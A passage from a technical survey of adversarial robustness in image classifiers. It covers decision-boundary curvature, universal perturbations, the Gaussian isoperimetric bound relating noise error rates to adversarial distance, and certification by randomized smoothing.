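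Fawzi and colleagues then took the span S of the first 200 vectors, which has 6.5% of the 3,072 dimensions. They added noise to the validation images, either from S or from the directions perpendicular to S, with lengths between 5% and 35% of a typical image's. Noise in S changed many more labels than equally long noise perpendicular to it. They concluded that the network is vulnerable along the curved directions and has learned to ignore the others.

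They also measured how much of various vectors lies in S. The table gives the length of each vector's projection onto S as a fraction of its full length.

| Vector | LeNet | NiN |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Adversarial perturbation | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Difference between two images | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Gradient of the image (a small shift of the picture) | 0.22 | 0.24 |

The value for random noise matches the geometric prediction, √(200/3,072) = 0.255. An adversarial perturbation for the LeNet has about 41% of its squared length in S.

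This projection can explain much of the noise experiment without any curvature. The adversarial perturbation is parallel to the boundary's normal, so 0.64 is also the length of the normal's shadow on S. If the boundary is flat and the noise has m dimensions, in which the normal's shadow has length c, the median distance along a random line is about 1.48·(√m/c)·r*. For the LeNet, this gives:

| Noise drawn from | Dimensions | Length of the normal's shadow | Median distance, flat boundary |
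|---|---|---|---|
| All directions | 3,072 | 1 | 82 r* |
| S | 200 | 0.64 | 33 r* |
| Directions perpendicular to S | 2,872 | 0.77 | 103 r* |

If the boundary were flat, noise of length 33 r* would give an error rate of 25% inside S and 1.7% outside. With correlated noise, too, only the variance along the normal matters.

The experiment shows that noise in S causes errors, but not that the boundary's curvature in S is the reason. The vertical axis in the plot by Fawzi and colleagues runs to 80%, which suggests that the error rate passed 50%. That would be stronger evidence of curvature if there were only two classes, because a single flat boundary can't produce such a rate. But a CIFAR-10 image has nine rival classes, and nine flat boundaries together can.

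### One perturbation for most images: the flat case

A universal perturbation is a single vector that changes the labels of most images when added to them. In 2017, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues proved two theorems on when short universal perturbations exist, one for flat boundaries and one for curved ones. In both, r* = 1 for every image, so the lengths below are multiples of r*.

The flat theorem makes two assumptions:

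- The boundary normals of almost all images lie close to one m-dimensional subspace, so that each normal's shadow on it has length at least 1 − ξ.
- Near each image, a vector v that is long enough to reach the tangent plane changes the label when one either adds it or subtracts it.

Allowing both signs is necessary because a vector that pushes images of one class across a plane pushes images of the other class away from it. Then for any δ there is a vector v of length at most

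√(e·m) / (δ(1 − ξ)), with e ≈ 2.718,

such that adding or subtracting v changes the label of at least a share 1 − δ of the images.

The proof draws v at random from the subspace. For any one image, a lemma of Dasgupta and Gupta shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the cosine between v and the normal's projection onto the subspace has an absolute value of at least δ/√(em). When this bound holds, a v of the stated length reaches the tangent plane. A random v therefore changes the labels of at least a fraction 1 − δ of the images on average, so at least one v must change the labels of at least that fraction.

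When noise is confined to an m-dimensional subspace, √m replaces the √d of ordinary noise. The normals to the decision boundaries of a linear classifier with L classes all lie in a subspace of L − 1 dimensions. For noise in that subspace, with ten classes and δ = 0.2, the theorem gives a length of at most 25 r* to reach the boundary, and the exact distribution of the cosine gives about 11 r*. Along a random line through a CIFAR-10 picture, the median distance to the boundary is 82 r*.

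In deep networks, the normals spread over more dimensions than there are classes, so the bound is large. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues concluded that the flat model only partly explains why universal perturbations of deep networks are so small.

### One perturbation for most images: the curved case

The second theorem drops the assumption about normals. It assumes instead that there is an m-dimensional subspace in which the boundary curves around almost every image. Take the plane that contains an image's normal and a random direction v in the subspace. For all but a fraction q of the directions v, the boundary in this plane must lie inside a disc that touches it at the nearest point, so that a step out of the disc changes the label. If the disc has radius 1/(2λ), there is a universal perturbation of length at most

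√(2 ln(2/δ)/m)/λ + 1/√λ

that changes the label of at least a share 1 − δ − q of the images. This time one sign is enough.

The proof again uses a random v from the subspace. A step of length ρ along v leaves the disc when

λρ² + (1 − 2λ)·ρ·cos θ ≥ 1 − λ,

where θ is the angle between v and the normal. If v is perpendicular to the normal, the step needs a length of √(1/λ − 1), which explains the term 1/√λ. If v points slightly away from the boundary, the step must be longer. In a subspace of m dimensions, cos θ is rarely much below −1/√m, which explains the other term.

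For example, a disc of radius 50 r* gives λ = 0.01. With m = 100 and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 34 r*. However, 10 r* is enough if the subspace is perpendicular to the normals.

The paper contains two minor errors that don't affect the result. It states the condition for changing the label with the inequality reversed, but the proof uses the correct direction. It also gives the disc's radius as 1/λ because its quadratic approximation omits the factor ½ in front of the second derivative.

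To test the theorem, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues averaged the projected Hessians at the boundary points of 100 CIFAR-10 training images and kept the leading eigenvectors. In small subspaces spanned by these eigenvectors, a LeNet's decision boundary curved, on average, around unseen images. Random vectors from such a subspace, scaled to one fifth of the length at which random noise fools the classifier on most images, changed the predicted labels of nearly 85% of validation images. An earlier algorithm, which builds a universal perturbation by going through the images repeatedly, did about as well but needed at least 2,000 training images. Vectors from the span of the boundary normals changed fewer labels.

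They also ran the older algorithm on LeNet and on CaffeNet, an ImageNet network, and plotted the boundary along the perturbations it found. The boundary curved strongly around the images, although the algorithm doesn't compute curvature. The boundary was nearly flat along random directions.

The theory also explains why retraining a network on universal perturbations helps little. Vectors drawn from the curved subspace have pairwise cosines below 0.1, so a network that resists some of them is still vulnerable to the rest. Networks also share some of these directions. For example, VGG-16's decision boundary mostly curved around images along a direction computed from CaffeNet.

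These results support the theorem's conclusion more than its assumptions. The curvature measurement is an average at the nearest boundary point, but the theorem needs the disc to bound the boundary over the whole length of the perturbation. The 85% isn't conclusive evidence of curvature either. In a ten-class linear classifier, a long enough vector sends every image to the same class, which changes about 90% of the labels if the classes are equally common. The poorer result for the span of the normals is better evidence, since that subspace should have done better under the flat theorem.

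### The directions a network classifies with

If the curved directions were useless for classification, ignoring them could make a network safer. Jetley, Lord and Torr tested this in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, using convolutional networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. For each class, they moved images from other classes to the boundary with that class, averaged the Hessians there, and sorted the eigenvectors of the average by curvature.

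Along the most positively curved directions, the score of the chosen class rose for many images until it was the highest. In one example, adding a faint diamond pattern to a photograph of a deer made the network label it "frog". Along the most negatively curved directions, the network stopped assigning images to the class. Along flat directions, the scores hardly changed, even over long distances.

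Subtracting the pattern also had roughly the same effect as adding it. A linear score can't behave this way, because a change that raises it when added must lower it when subtracted. This symmetry is the most direct evidence that curvature, and not only the position of the normals, matters in these directions.

Jetley and colleagues then projected the images onto a few directions per class and measured accuracy. In many cases, the network classified about as well from a few strongly curved directions as from the whole image, while the flattest directions were of little use. Several kinds of adversarial perturbation were concentrated in the same useful directions. Jetley and colleagues infer that suppressing these directions to make a network robust would also reduce its accuracy.

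Their experiment with AlexNet on 2,000 ImageNet pictures supports this. They shrank each picture from 227 to 100 pixels on a side and enlarged it again, which removes fine detail. Accuracy fell from 57.75% to 48.10%, and perturbations computed for the original network now changed only 41.65% of labels instead of all of them. Making the perturbations ten times as large raised that rate to 88.30%, though their norm was still only about 1.5% of the image's. An attack designed for the altered network would need even smaller perturbations.

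The curved directions can decide the class even though images differ mostly outside S. In the measurements of Fawzi and colleagues, the difference between two images had only a tenth of its length in S. However, the distance between two photographs is usually about the norm of either one, and a tenth of that distance is several times the length of an adversarial perturbation.

Jetley and colleagues also found that they didn't need second derivatives. The leading singular vectors of a large set of DeepFool perturbations, which follow the normals, gave nearly the same accuracy curves. A simple example shows why. Suppose a class score contains the term ½a·s², where s is the image's component along some direction. The second derivative along that direction is a for every image. The first derivative is a·s, which differs between images, but its magnitude is large on average when a is large. A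 strongly curved direction is therefore also prominent in the normals. If a is positive, moving an image by t along the direction changes the score by a·s·t + ½a·t², which is positive for every image once |t| is large enough, whatever the sign of t. This term alone would produce shared curvature, symmetric responses and universal perturbations.

### Does curvature cause vulnerability?

Under the 2016 theorem, random noise must be about √d times as long as an adversarial perturbation to cross a boundary with low curvature. This seems to imply that flat boundaries cause adversarial fragility. A year later, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, an overlapping group, attributed the success of universal perturbations to high curvature instead.

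The two claims are about different quantities. The 2016 theorem fixes the ratio of the random-noise distance to the adversarial distance r*, but it doesn't determine r*. If a flat boundary moves from 0.1 to 1 away from an image, both distances grow tenfold and the ratio stays the same. The universal theorems don't determine r* either, since they set it to 1. They bound the ratio of the universal perturbation's length to r*.

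A boundary can be robust to random noise and still curve strongly around the image in a few shared directions, because this robustness depends on the sum of the principal curvatures, which can be small even then. Random noise then has to be about √d·r* long to reach the boundary, while a much shorter vector in the shared directions is enough.

The 2016 theorem's condition limits curvature in every direction, so even a few strongly curved directions can violate it. Suppose curvature alone explains why universal vectors needed only a fifth of the random-noise length. The median flat distance is 82 r*, so a fifth is about 16 r*. A perpendicular step of that length reaches the boundary if the boundary's radius of curvature is about 135 r*, which makes the curvature times r* about 0.007. For random subspaces with 1% of the dimensions, the theorem allows at most 0.0008. The √(d/m) rule can still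 hold for such a network, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

Curvature does not necessarily make r* itself small. Bending a boundary around its nearest point leaves r* unchanged as long as no other part comes closer to the image. With the classifiers of line pictures, the flat boundary was even much closer to the images than the creased one.

Still, Paiton and colleagues report a positive correlation between curvature and fragility in trained networks, mainly from comparing ordinary networks with adversarially trained ones. Part of this correlation would arise even if the boundaries had the same shape and differed only in scale. Curvature is one over a length, so doubling all distances doubles r* and halves every curvature. The product of curvature and r* stays the same, so, unlike either quantity alone, it can show whether the shape has changed.

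The MNIST results also complicate the pattern. Adversarially trained MNIST networks withstood much longer perturbations than their CIFAR-10 counterparts, with accuracies of 69% and 3% at length 2. Yet within adversarial subspaces, the MNIST network's boundary was more curved than the CIFAR-10 network's.

### Training a network to be less curved

A correlation can't settle which way the cause runs, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues changed the curvature directly, in work first released in 2018. They began with a bound for two classes. Let ℓ be the training loss at the image, g the length of its gradient, c the increase in loss that changes the label, and ν the largest eigenvalue of the loss's Hessian. If the loss is quadratic near the image and ν is positive, then

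(g/ν)·(√(1 + 2νc/g²) − 1) ≤ r* ≤ (g_u/ν)·(√(1 + 2νc/g_u²) − 1),

where g_u is the size of the gradient's component along the most curved direction. The lower bound follows from the fastest possible increase in the loss, and the upper bound from walking along the most curved direction. Both fall as ν grows. With g = c = 1 and g_u = 0.5, r* lies between 1 and 2 when ν is close to zero, between 0.73 and 1 when ν = 1, and between 0.36 and 0.40 when ν = 10.

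However, this is the curvature of the loss, which doesn't bend the boundary if it lies along the gradient. The two bounds then coincide, and the curvature only makes the loss rise faster towards the boundary, so the boundary is closer than one would estimate from the gradient at the image. Even a perfectly flat boundary can be close to an image because the loss is curved.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' training method, curvature regularization (CURE), penalises the squared change in the loss's gradient over a short step along the signs of the gradient's entries. They trained existing CIFAR-10 networks with this penalty for 20 more epochs, then attacked them with 20 steps of projected gradient descent that could change each pixel value by up to 8 grey levels.

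| Accuracy | Ordinary training | CURE | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, clean images | 94.9% | 81.2% | 79.4% |
| ResNet-18, attacked images | 0.0% | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| WideResNet, clean images | 94.6% | 83.1% | 87.3% |
| WideResNet, attacked images | 0.0% | 41.4% | 45.8% |

The network might have become harder to attack only because its gradients had become misleading. To check this, they attacked the WideResNet with up to 100 gradient steps, which lowered its accuracy only to 41.1%. An attack that doesn't use gradients was weaker, leaving accuracy at 44.5%. They conclude that lower curvature is a driving cause of the robustness that adversarial training gives, rather than a by-product. They take this as evidence against the hypothesis that networks are fragile because they are too linear.

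The experiment is good evidence that a loss with a steadier gradient makes a network more robust, but weaker evidence about boundary curvature. The penalty mostly acts along the gradient, and it can also shrink if the gradient becomes smaller, which by the same bound increases r*. The experiment doesn't separate these effects.

Conversely, penalising the gradient's size can also reduce curvature. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) reports that this penalty and adversarial training each reduced a normalised measure of curvature by more than three orders of magnitude. Of the two robust networks, the adversarially trained one had slightly higher curvature.

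More recent work also associates flatness with robustness but doesn't isolate the cause. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) describes a training loss that made a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 more robust and gave it a flatter loss around its inputs, with smaller dominant eigenvalues. The review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) treats flatness as a general property of more robust models.

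Flatness also helps the attacker in one respect, by making the nearest point on the boundary easier to find. Before adversarial training, a single gradient step that changed each value by at most 4 grey levels reduced the ResNet-18's accuracy to 38.0%, and 20 smaller steps reduced it to 0.2%. After adversarial training, the boundary was farther away and accuracy was 61.0% and 56.9% respectively, so the single step was nearly as effective as the 20 smaller ones.

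## From errors under noise to the nearest error

A noise test needs only the classifier's labels, whereas finding the exact adversarial distance means solving an NP-hard problem for every image, as Ford and colleagues point out. It would therefore be useful to infer the adversarial distance from the error rate under noise. If the boundary is flat and the error rate is μ at noise level σ, the half-space formula gives the exact distance to the nearest error, −σΦ⁻¹(μ). Without any assumption about the boundary, the same number still bounds the distance to the nearest error from the noisy images, but not from the clean one.

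### The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality

Let E be the set of points where the classifier's label is wrong, meaning different from the label of the clean image x₀. Add Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to x₀, and let μ be the probability that the noisy image lands in E. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which Borell proved in 1975, states that for any distance s the noisy image lies within s of E with probability at least

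Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + s/σ).

The inequality holds for every classifier because E can have any shape and any number of pieces. If μ is below ½ and s = −σΦ⁻¹(μ), the probability is at least Φ(0) = ½, so the median distance from a noisy image to its nearest error is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

The inequality is related to an older fact about the plane. Of all regions with the same area, a disc has the shortest perimeter, so it gains the least area when widened by a thin strip. Similarly, of all regions with the same Gaussian probability, a half-space gains the least probability when widened. Widening a half-space by s moves its edge from distance a to distance a − s from x₀, so its probability rises from Φ(−a/σ) to Φ((s − a)/σ), which is exactly the bound. One proof starts from the corresponding fact for a sphere, where caps gain the least. When the sphere has very many dimensions, a few coordinates of a random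 point on it are approximately Gaussian, and the caps turn into half-spaces.

For μ = 1%, −Φ⁻¹(μ) is 2.33, so half of all noisy images lie within 2.33σ of an error. The table lists this distance and the distance within which 90% of noisy images lie, for σ = 0.1 and pixel values from 0 to 1. At this σ, the noise in a CIFAR-10 image has a length of about 5.54.

| Error rate under noise | Half of noisy images are within | 90% are within |
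|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.13 | 0.26 |
| 1% | 0.23 | 0.36 |
| 0.1% | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| 1 in a million | 0.48 | 0.60 |

Reducing the error rate from 1% to one in a million only doubles the distance to the nearest error. Ford and colleagues point out that with noise of σ = 0.6, the error rate must be below 10⁻¹⁵ for the nearest error to be 5 units away. A change of that size to an ImageNet picture is still barely visible.

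In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) had proved a similar bound for a simple artificial dataset, relating a classifier's error rate to the average distance to the nearest error. Such a proof requires knowing the exact distribution of the images. Nobody knows the distribution of natural photographs, but the distribution of noisy copies of one photograph is known, so Ford and colleagues studied noisy images.

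### Why the bound does not cover the clean image

In high dimensions, nearly all noisy copies of an image are about σ√d away from it, so the clean image is not typical of its noisy copies. It can be much farther from the nearest error than they are.

Suppose the region with the correct label is a ball of radius σ√d centred on the clean image. About half of the noisy copies then fall just outside the ball and get a wrong label. The median noisy copy is at the boundary, as the inequality requires for μ = ½. But the clean image is σ√d from the nearest error, which is 5.54 units for a CIFAR-10 image with σ = 0.1.

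A slightly larger ball, with a radius of 5.71, lowers the error rate to 1%. The median noisy copy is then 0.17 from an error, within the bound of 0.23. The half-space formula would also place the clean image 0.23 from an error, but the actual distance is about 25 times larger.

The inference to the clean image works only if the boundary is nearly flat, and the parabola model of the boundary indicates how flat. If K is again the sum of the principal curvatures at the nearest boundary point, the boundary bends towards the image by an average of σ²K/2 over the length of the noise, and the error rate is about

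Φ(−r*/σ + σK/2),

and the half-space formula returns r* − σ²K/2 instead of r*. This assumes that the curvature persists over the whole length of the noise and that no few directions dominate it. For the two spheres of radius 100 around or beside a CIFAR-10 image, the expression gives the error rates of 98% and 2 in 100,000 found earlier from the exact geometry.

At the noise level that produces 1% errors, r*K = 1 makes the inferred distance about 8% too short, and r*K = −1 makes it about 11% too long. Overestimating the distance is the dangerous error because it makes the classifier look safer than it is, and the boundaries of trained networks tend to have negative curvature on balance. If r*K is below about −2.7, noise of any strength causes errors in fewer than 1% of cases. At r*K = −4.6, the value that would explain the LeNet's semi-random distances, the error rate would never exceed 0.12%,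 however small r* is.

### Measurements on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Ford and colleagues tested the half-space formula on clean images. For each test image, they found the noise level σ at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies. They then used projected gradient descent to search for the nearest error and compared its distance with 2.33σ, the distance the formula predicts. The networks included ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models, versions trained on images with Gaussian noise of σ up to 0.4, and an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model.

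Most of the results lay close to the half-space line. Each point in the plot is the median of 50 images, which hides differences between individual images. The search for the nearest error stopped at a distance of 1, so the plot can't show larger distances. Training on noise and adversarial training both increased the tolerated noise and the distance to the nearest error, but noise training had more effect on the tolerated noise and adversarial training had more effect on the distance.

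The adversarially trained network was farthest from the line, and its measured distance to the nearest error was larger than the formula predicts. The boundary may curve around the image, or the search may have missed the nearest error, since projected gradient descent, like DeepFool, can overestimate the distance but not underestimate it.

Two of their examples show how far single images can be from the line. The first is a CIFAR-10 picture that the network labelled "frog" in 0.21% of cases under noise of σ = 0.04. The attack found a frog error at distance 0.159. Ford and colleagues give the half-space prediction as 0.081, but an error rate of 0.21% corresponds to 0.115. A prediction of 0.081 would need a rate of 2.1%, so one of the printed figures is probably wrong. In either case, the nearest frog error found was 1.4 to 2 times as far away as predicted.

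The other example is an ImageNet photograph of a panda, with noise of σ = 0.08. The network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies "miniature poodle", which predicts a poodle error at a distance of 0.246, and the attack found one at 0.189. An attack that could choose any wrong label found an "indri" (a lemur) at 0.024. If the boundary at that distance were flat, the network would label 38% of the noisy copies "indri". Ford and colleagues don't report how many received that label. If far fewer did, the boundary with "indri" is not flat over the length of the noise.

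They also tested the isoperimetric bound. For each test image, they drew 1,000 noisy copies, searched for the error nearest to each copy, and took the median distance. For all five networks, this median was close to the upper limit set by the bound. The search overestimates distances, so the true medians may be further below the limit. Ford and colleagues conclude that adversarial training made the CIFAR-10 network more robust to small perturbations mainly by reducing its error rate under noise.

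Increasing the distance from noisy images to errors therefore requires very low error rates, which are hard to reach. A CIFAR-10 network trained on noise of σ = 0.15 correctly labelled 99.9% of noisy training images but only 77.5% of noisy test images. Errors also occur on many different images. For a network trained and tested at σ = 0.1, about 40% of test images had an error rate of at least 0.1%, so by the bound, the typical noisy copy of each of these images is within 0.31 of an error.

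Ford and colleagues recommend noise tests as a check on proposed defences. They tested several published ImageNet defences that other researchers had already broken, including JPEG compression and random resizing, and none improved accuracy under Gaussian noise. This test could have shown the inventors that their defences only hid the gradients that attacks rely on.

A network can also fail the check even though it resists small perturbations. An adversarially trained MNIST network withstood small changes to every pixel, yet at σ = 0.3 it classified only 78.2% of noisy digits correctly, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. With 20% of the pixels set to black, it classified 27.5% correctly and the ordinary network 81.4%. The adversarially trained network appears to have learnt to threshold each pixel, which cancels small changes and makes its response to the image far from linear.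 The perturbations it resists are bounded in ℓ∞ norm, so the comparison is not an exact test of the ℓ2 formula, but it shows that adversarial robustness and noise robustness can move in opposite directions.

### Errors that noise never finds

A low error rate under noise does not put a lower limit on the distance to the nearest error either. Take a CIFAR-10 image and noise with σ = 0.1, and suppose the only misclassified region is a long cylinder that points straight away from the image. Its near end is 0.23 from the image, and its radius is 2.77, half the typical length of the noise. A flat boundary 0.23 from the image would produce 1% errors. To land in the cylinder, the noise would need a component perpendicular to the cylinder's axis shorter than 2.77, but that component is nearly always about 5.54 long. The probability of landing in the cylinder is below 10⁻⁴²⁰, so no practical noise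 test would find the region, even though it is 24 times as wide as its distance from the image.

The 2016 theorem of Fawzi and colleagues excludes such a cylindrical region by limiting the inscribed-ball curvature. For the theorem to apply to a single random line through a CIFAR-10 image, a ball of radius more than 10 million times r* must fit inside the other class's region, but the largest ball that fits inside the cylinder has a radius of 12 r*.

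The noise test can also overestimate the distance to the nearest error when the errors form a thin sheet, even though most random lines cross it. If the wrong label fills the space between two parallel planes, at distances of 0.1 and 0.101 from the image, Gaussian noise of σ = 0.1 lands between them only 0.24% of the time. The half-space formula would then give a distance of 0.28 instead of 0.1. The limit on the inscribed-ball curvature rules out this case too.

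Errors can also escape a noise test when the boundary is perfectly flat, simply because the noise is too short. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, bound the chance of finding an error in this case. If the plane is at distance ε and the noise is uniform in a ball of radius δ, the noisy image crosses the plane with probability at most

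½·(1 − ε²/δ²)^(d/2).

For a CIFAR-10 picture and δ = 10ε, this is about 1 in 10 million. They proved a similar, more complicated bound for boundaries that are warped planes with limited steepness.

Their experiments measured ε as the length of the shortest label-changing step along the gradient of the loss. They then applied 2,000 random perturbations of up to five or ten times that length to each image, and counted the images whose label changed at least once. The table compares their test-set results with the values for a flat boundary at distance ε, which are not in the paper but follow from the geometry of the ball. Every dataset except ImageNet was split into two-class problems, and its figures are medians over several of them.

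| Dataset | d | Measured, 5ε | Flat, 5ε | Measured, 10ε | Flat, 10ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 784 | 13.4% | 0.001% | 57.4% | 99% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 2,700 | 5.1% | 0% | 36.1% | 0.02% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 2.6% | 0% | 40.6% | 0.003% |
| ImageNet, VGG-19 | 150,528 | – | – | 1.4% | 0% |

On CIFAR-10, noise changes the label over 10,000 times as often as a flat boundary at distance ε would allow, although Sutton and colleagues stress how rarely it does so. The rate is probably this high because ε overestimates the true distance to the boundary. They acknowledge that ε is only an upper bound, because they searched along a single direction. If the true distance on CIFAR-10 were ε/1.6, a flat boundary would give errors for half of the images at 10ε. An overestimate can't explain the Fashion-MNIST result at 10ε, where noise causes fewer errors than a flat boundary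 would give. For many of those images, the boundary must curve away from the image or the region beyond it must be limited in size.

Sutton and colleagues also describe a case in which random noise does cause errors. The data of two classes fill two half-balls of radius 1 that touch along their flat faces, with the boundary between them. In high dimensions, most points of a half-ball are within about 1/√d of its flat face, and noise of length δ moves a point towards the face by about δ/√d, a similar distance. A short calculation gives an error rate of arctan(δ)/π, or 25% for δ = 1, in any high dimension. If a fixed gap separates the classes, the error rate instead falls exponentially with d. They conclude that the gap makes adversarial examples hard to find by random sampling. This follows from the √d law, by which noise of fixed length causes errors only if r* shrinks as fast as 1/√d.

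From these bounds, they argue that methods which use random noise to detect or certify against adversarial attacks need a number of samples that grows exponentially with d. That is true if the length of the noise stays fixed. But Gaussian noise of fixed σ has length σ√d, and with δ = σ√d their bound approaches ½·exp(−ε²/(2σ²)), which does not depend on d. For ε = 0.23 and σ = 0.1, the bound is about 4% and the true error rate is 1%, so a few hundred samples are enough to find an error.

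Their experiments with noise during training seem to contradict those of Ford and colleagues, but the two results are compatible. On CIFAR-10, they found that training with noise hardly reduced the share of images with an adversarial example and greatly reduced accuracy. They counted any label-changing step of length up to 5 as an adversarial example, so a network whose adversarial distances had doubled from 0.5 to 1 would have scored the same as before.

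### Randomized smoothing

There is one way to get a guaranteed distance from noise statistics without any assumption about curvature, which is to change the classifier. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any base classifier f and define a smoothed classifier g. The label g(x) is the one that f gives most often to copies of x with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. If f returns the most common label with probability p_A and every other label with probability at most p_B, then g keeps its label under every perturbation shorter than

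R = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

With two classes, p_B = 1 − p_A and the radius is σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

The two-class case can be proved by finding the base classifier f that loses the most votes when the image is shifted by a vector of length s. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma from hypothesis testing, this f gives the wrong label to the points whose probability density grows by the largest factor under the shift. For Gaussian noise, these points form a half-space whose boundary is perpendicular to the shift. The original label then keeps a share of Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − s/σ) of the votes, which is a majority when s < σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

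Cohen and colleagues also proved that no larger radius can be certified from the two probabilities alone. For a two-class linear classifier, g equals f and R is the exact distance to the boundary, so the formula becomes the half-space formula.

Neither counterexample contradicts the guarantee, because the certified radius applies to the smoothed classifier g, not to f. At the centre of the ball of radius σ√d, half of the noisy copies are misclassified, so the certified radius is zero even though the nearest error of f is 5.54 away. In the cylinder example, f changes its label at a distance of 0.23, but the noisy copies almost never land there. The cylinder therefore has almost no effect on g, whose certified radius can be larger than 0.23.

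If σ = 0.25 and 99% of the noisy copies get the same label, then R = 0.25 × 2.33 = 0.58. In practice one has to estimate p_A by sampling. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image and allowed a 0.1% chance that a certificate is wrong. If 99,000 of the copies agree, the lower confidence limit for p_A is about 98.9%, and the radius drops slightly to 0.57. Even if all 100,000 agree, the limit is 99.993% and the radius is 3.8σ, or 0.95. Certifying a radius of 4σ would take about 220,000 copies.

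The method needs a base classifier that recognises noisy images, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noise. Their results for ImageNet use a different σ for different radii:

| σ | Correct without perturbation | Correct and certified |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% at radius 0.5 |
| 0.50 | 57% | 37% at radius 1, 19% at radius 2 |
| 1.00 | 44% | 12% at radius 3 |

For comparison, Moosavi Dezfooli's figures imply an adversarial distance of about 0.2 for typical ImageNet pictures and ordinary networks. The procedure lowers accuracy, more so as σ grows, and requires a lot of computation. Certifying one ImageNet picture took 110 seconds. Predicting without a certificate took 0.15 seconds with 100 noisy copies, but the procedure abstained on 12% of pictures because the vote was too close.

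These drawbacks remain the main objections to smoothing. *LipNeXt* (2026), which presents a competing method with deterministic guarantees, says smoothing takes thousands to tens of thousands of network evaluations per image. It also objects that a certificate can be false, and considers even an error rate below 0.1% too high for security-critical uses. *Position* (2025) calls the approach of Cohen and colleagues and its successors the best-performing way to derive certificates from smoothing, and gives the same formula for the radius.

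Recent work has extended smoothing beyond image classifiers, but the restriction to g remains. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) certifies the image part of a prompt, but not the text, for models that take both. *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* (2026) applies smoothing to predictors with random outputs, and warns against using it where the result has to match the original predictor, as in physical simulations.
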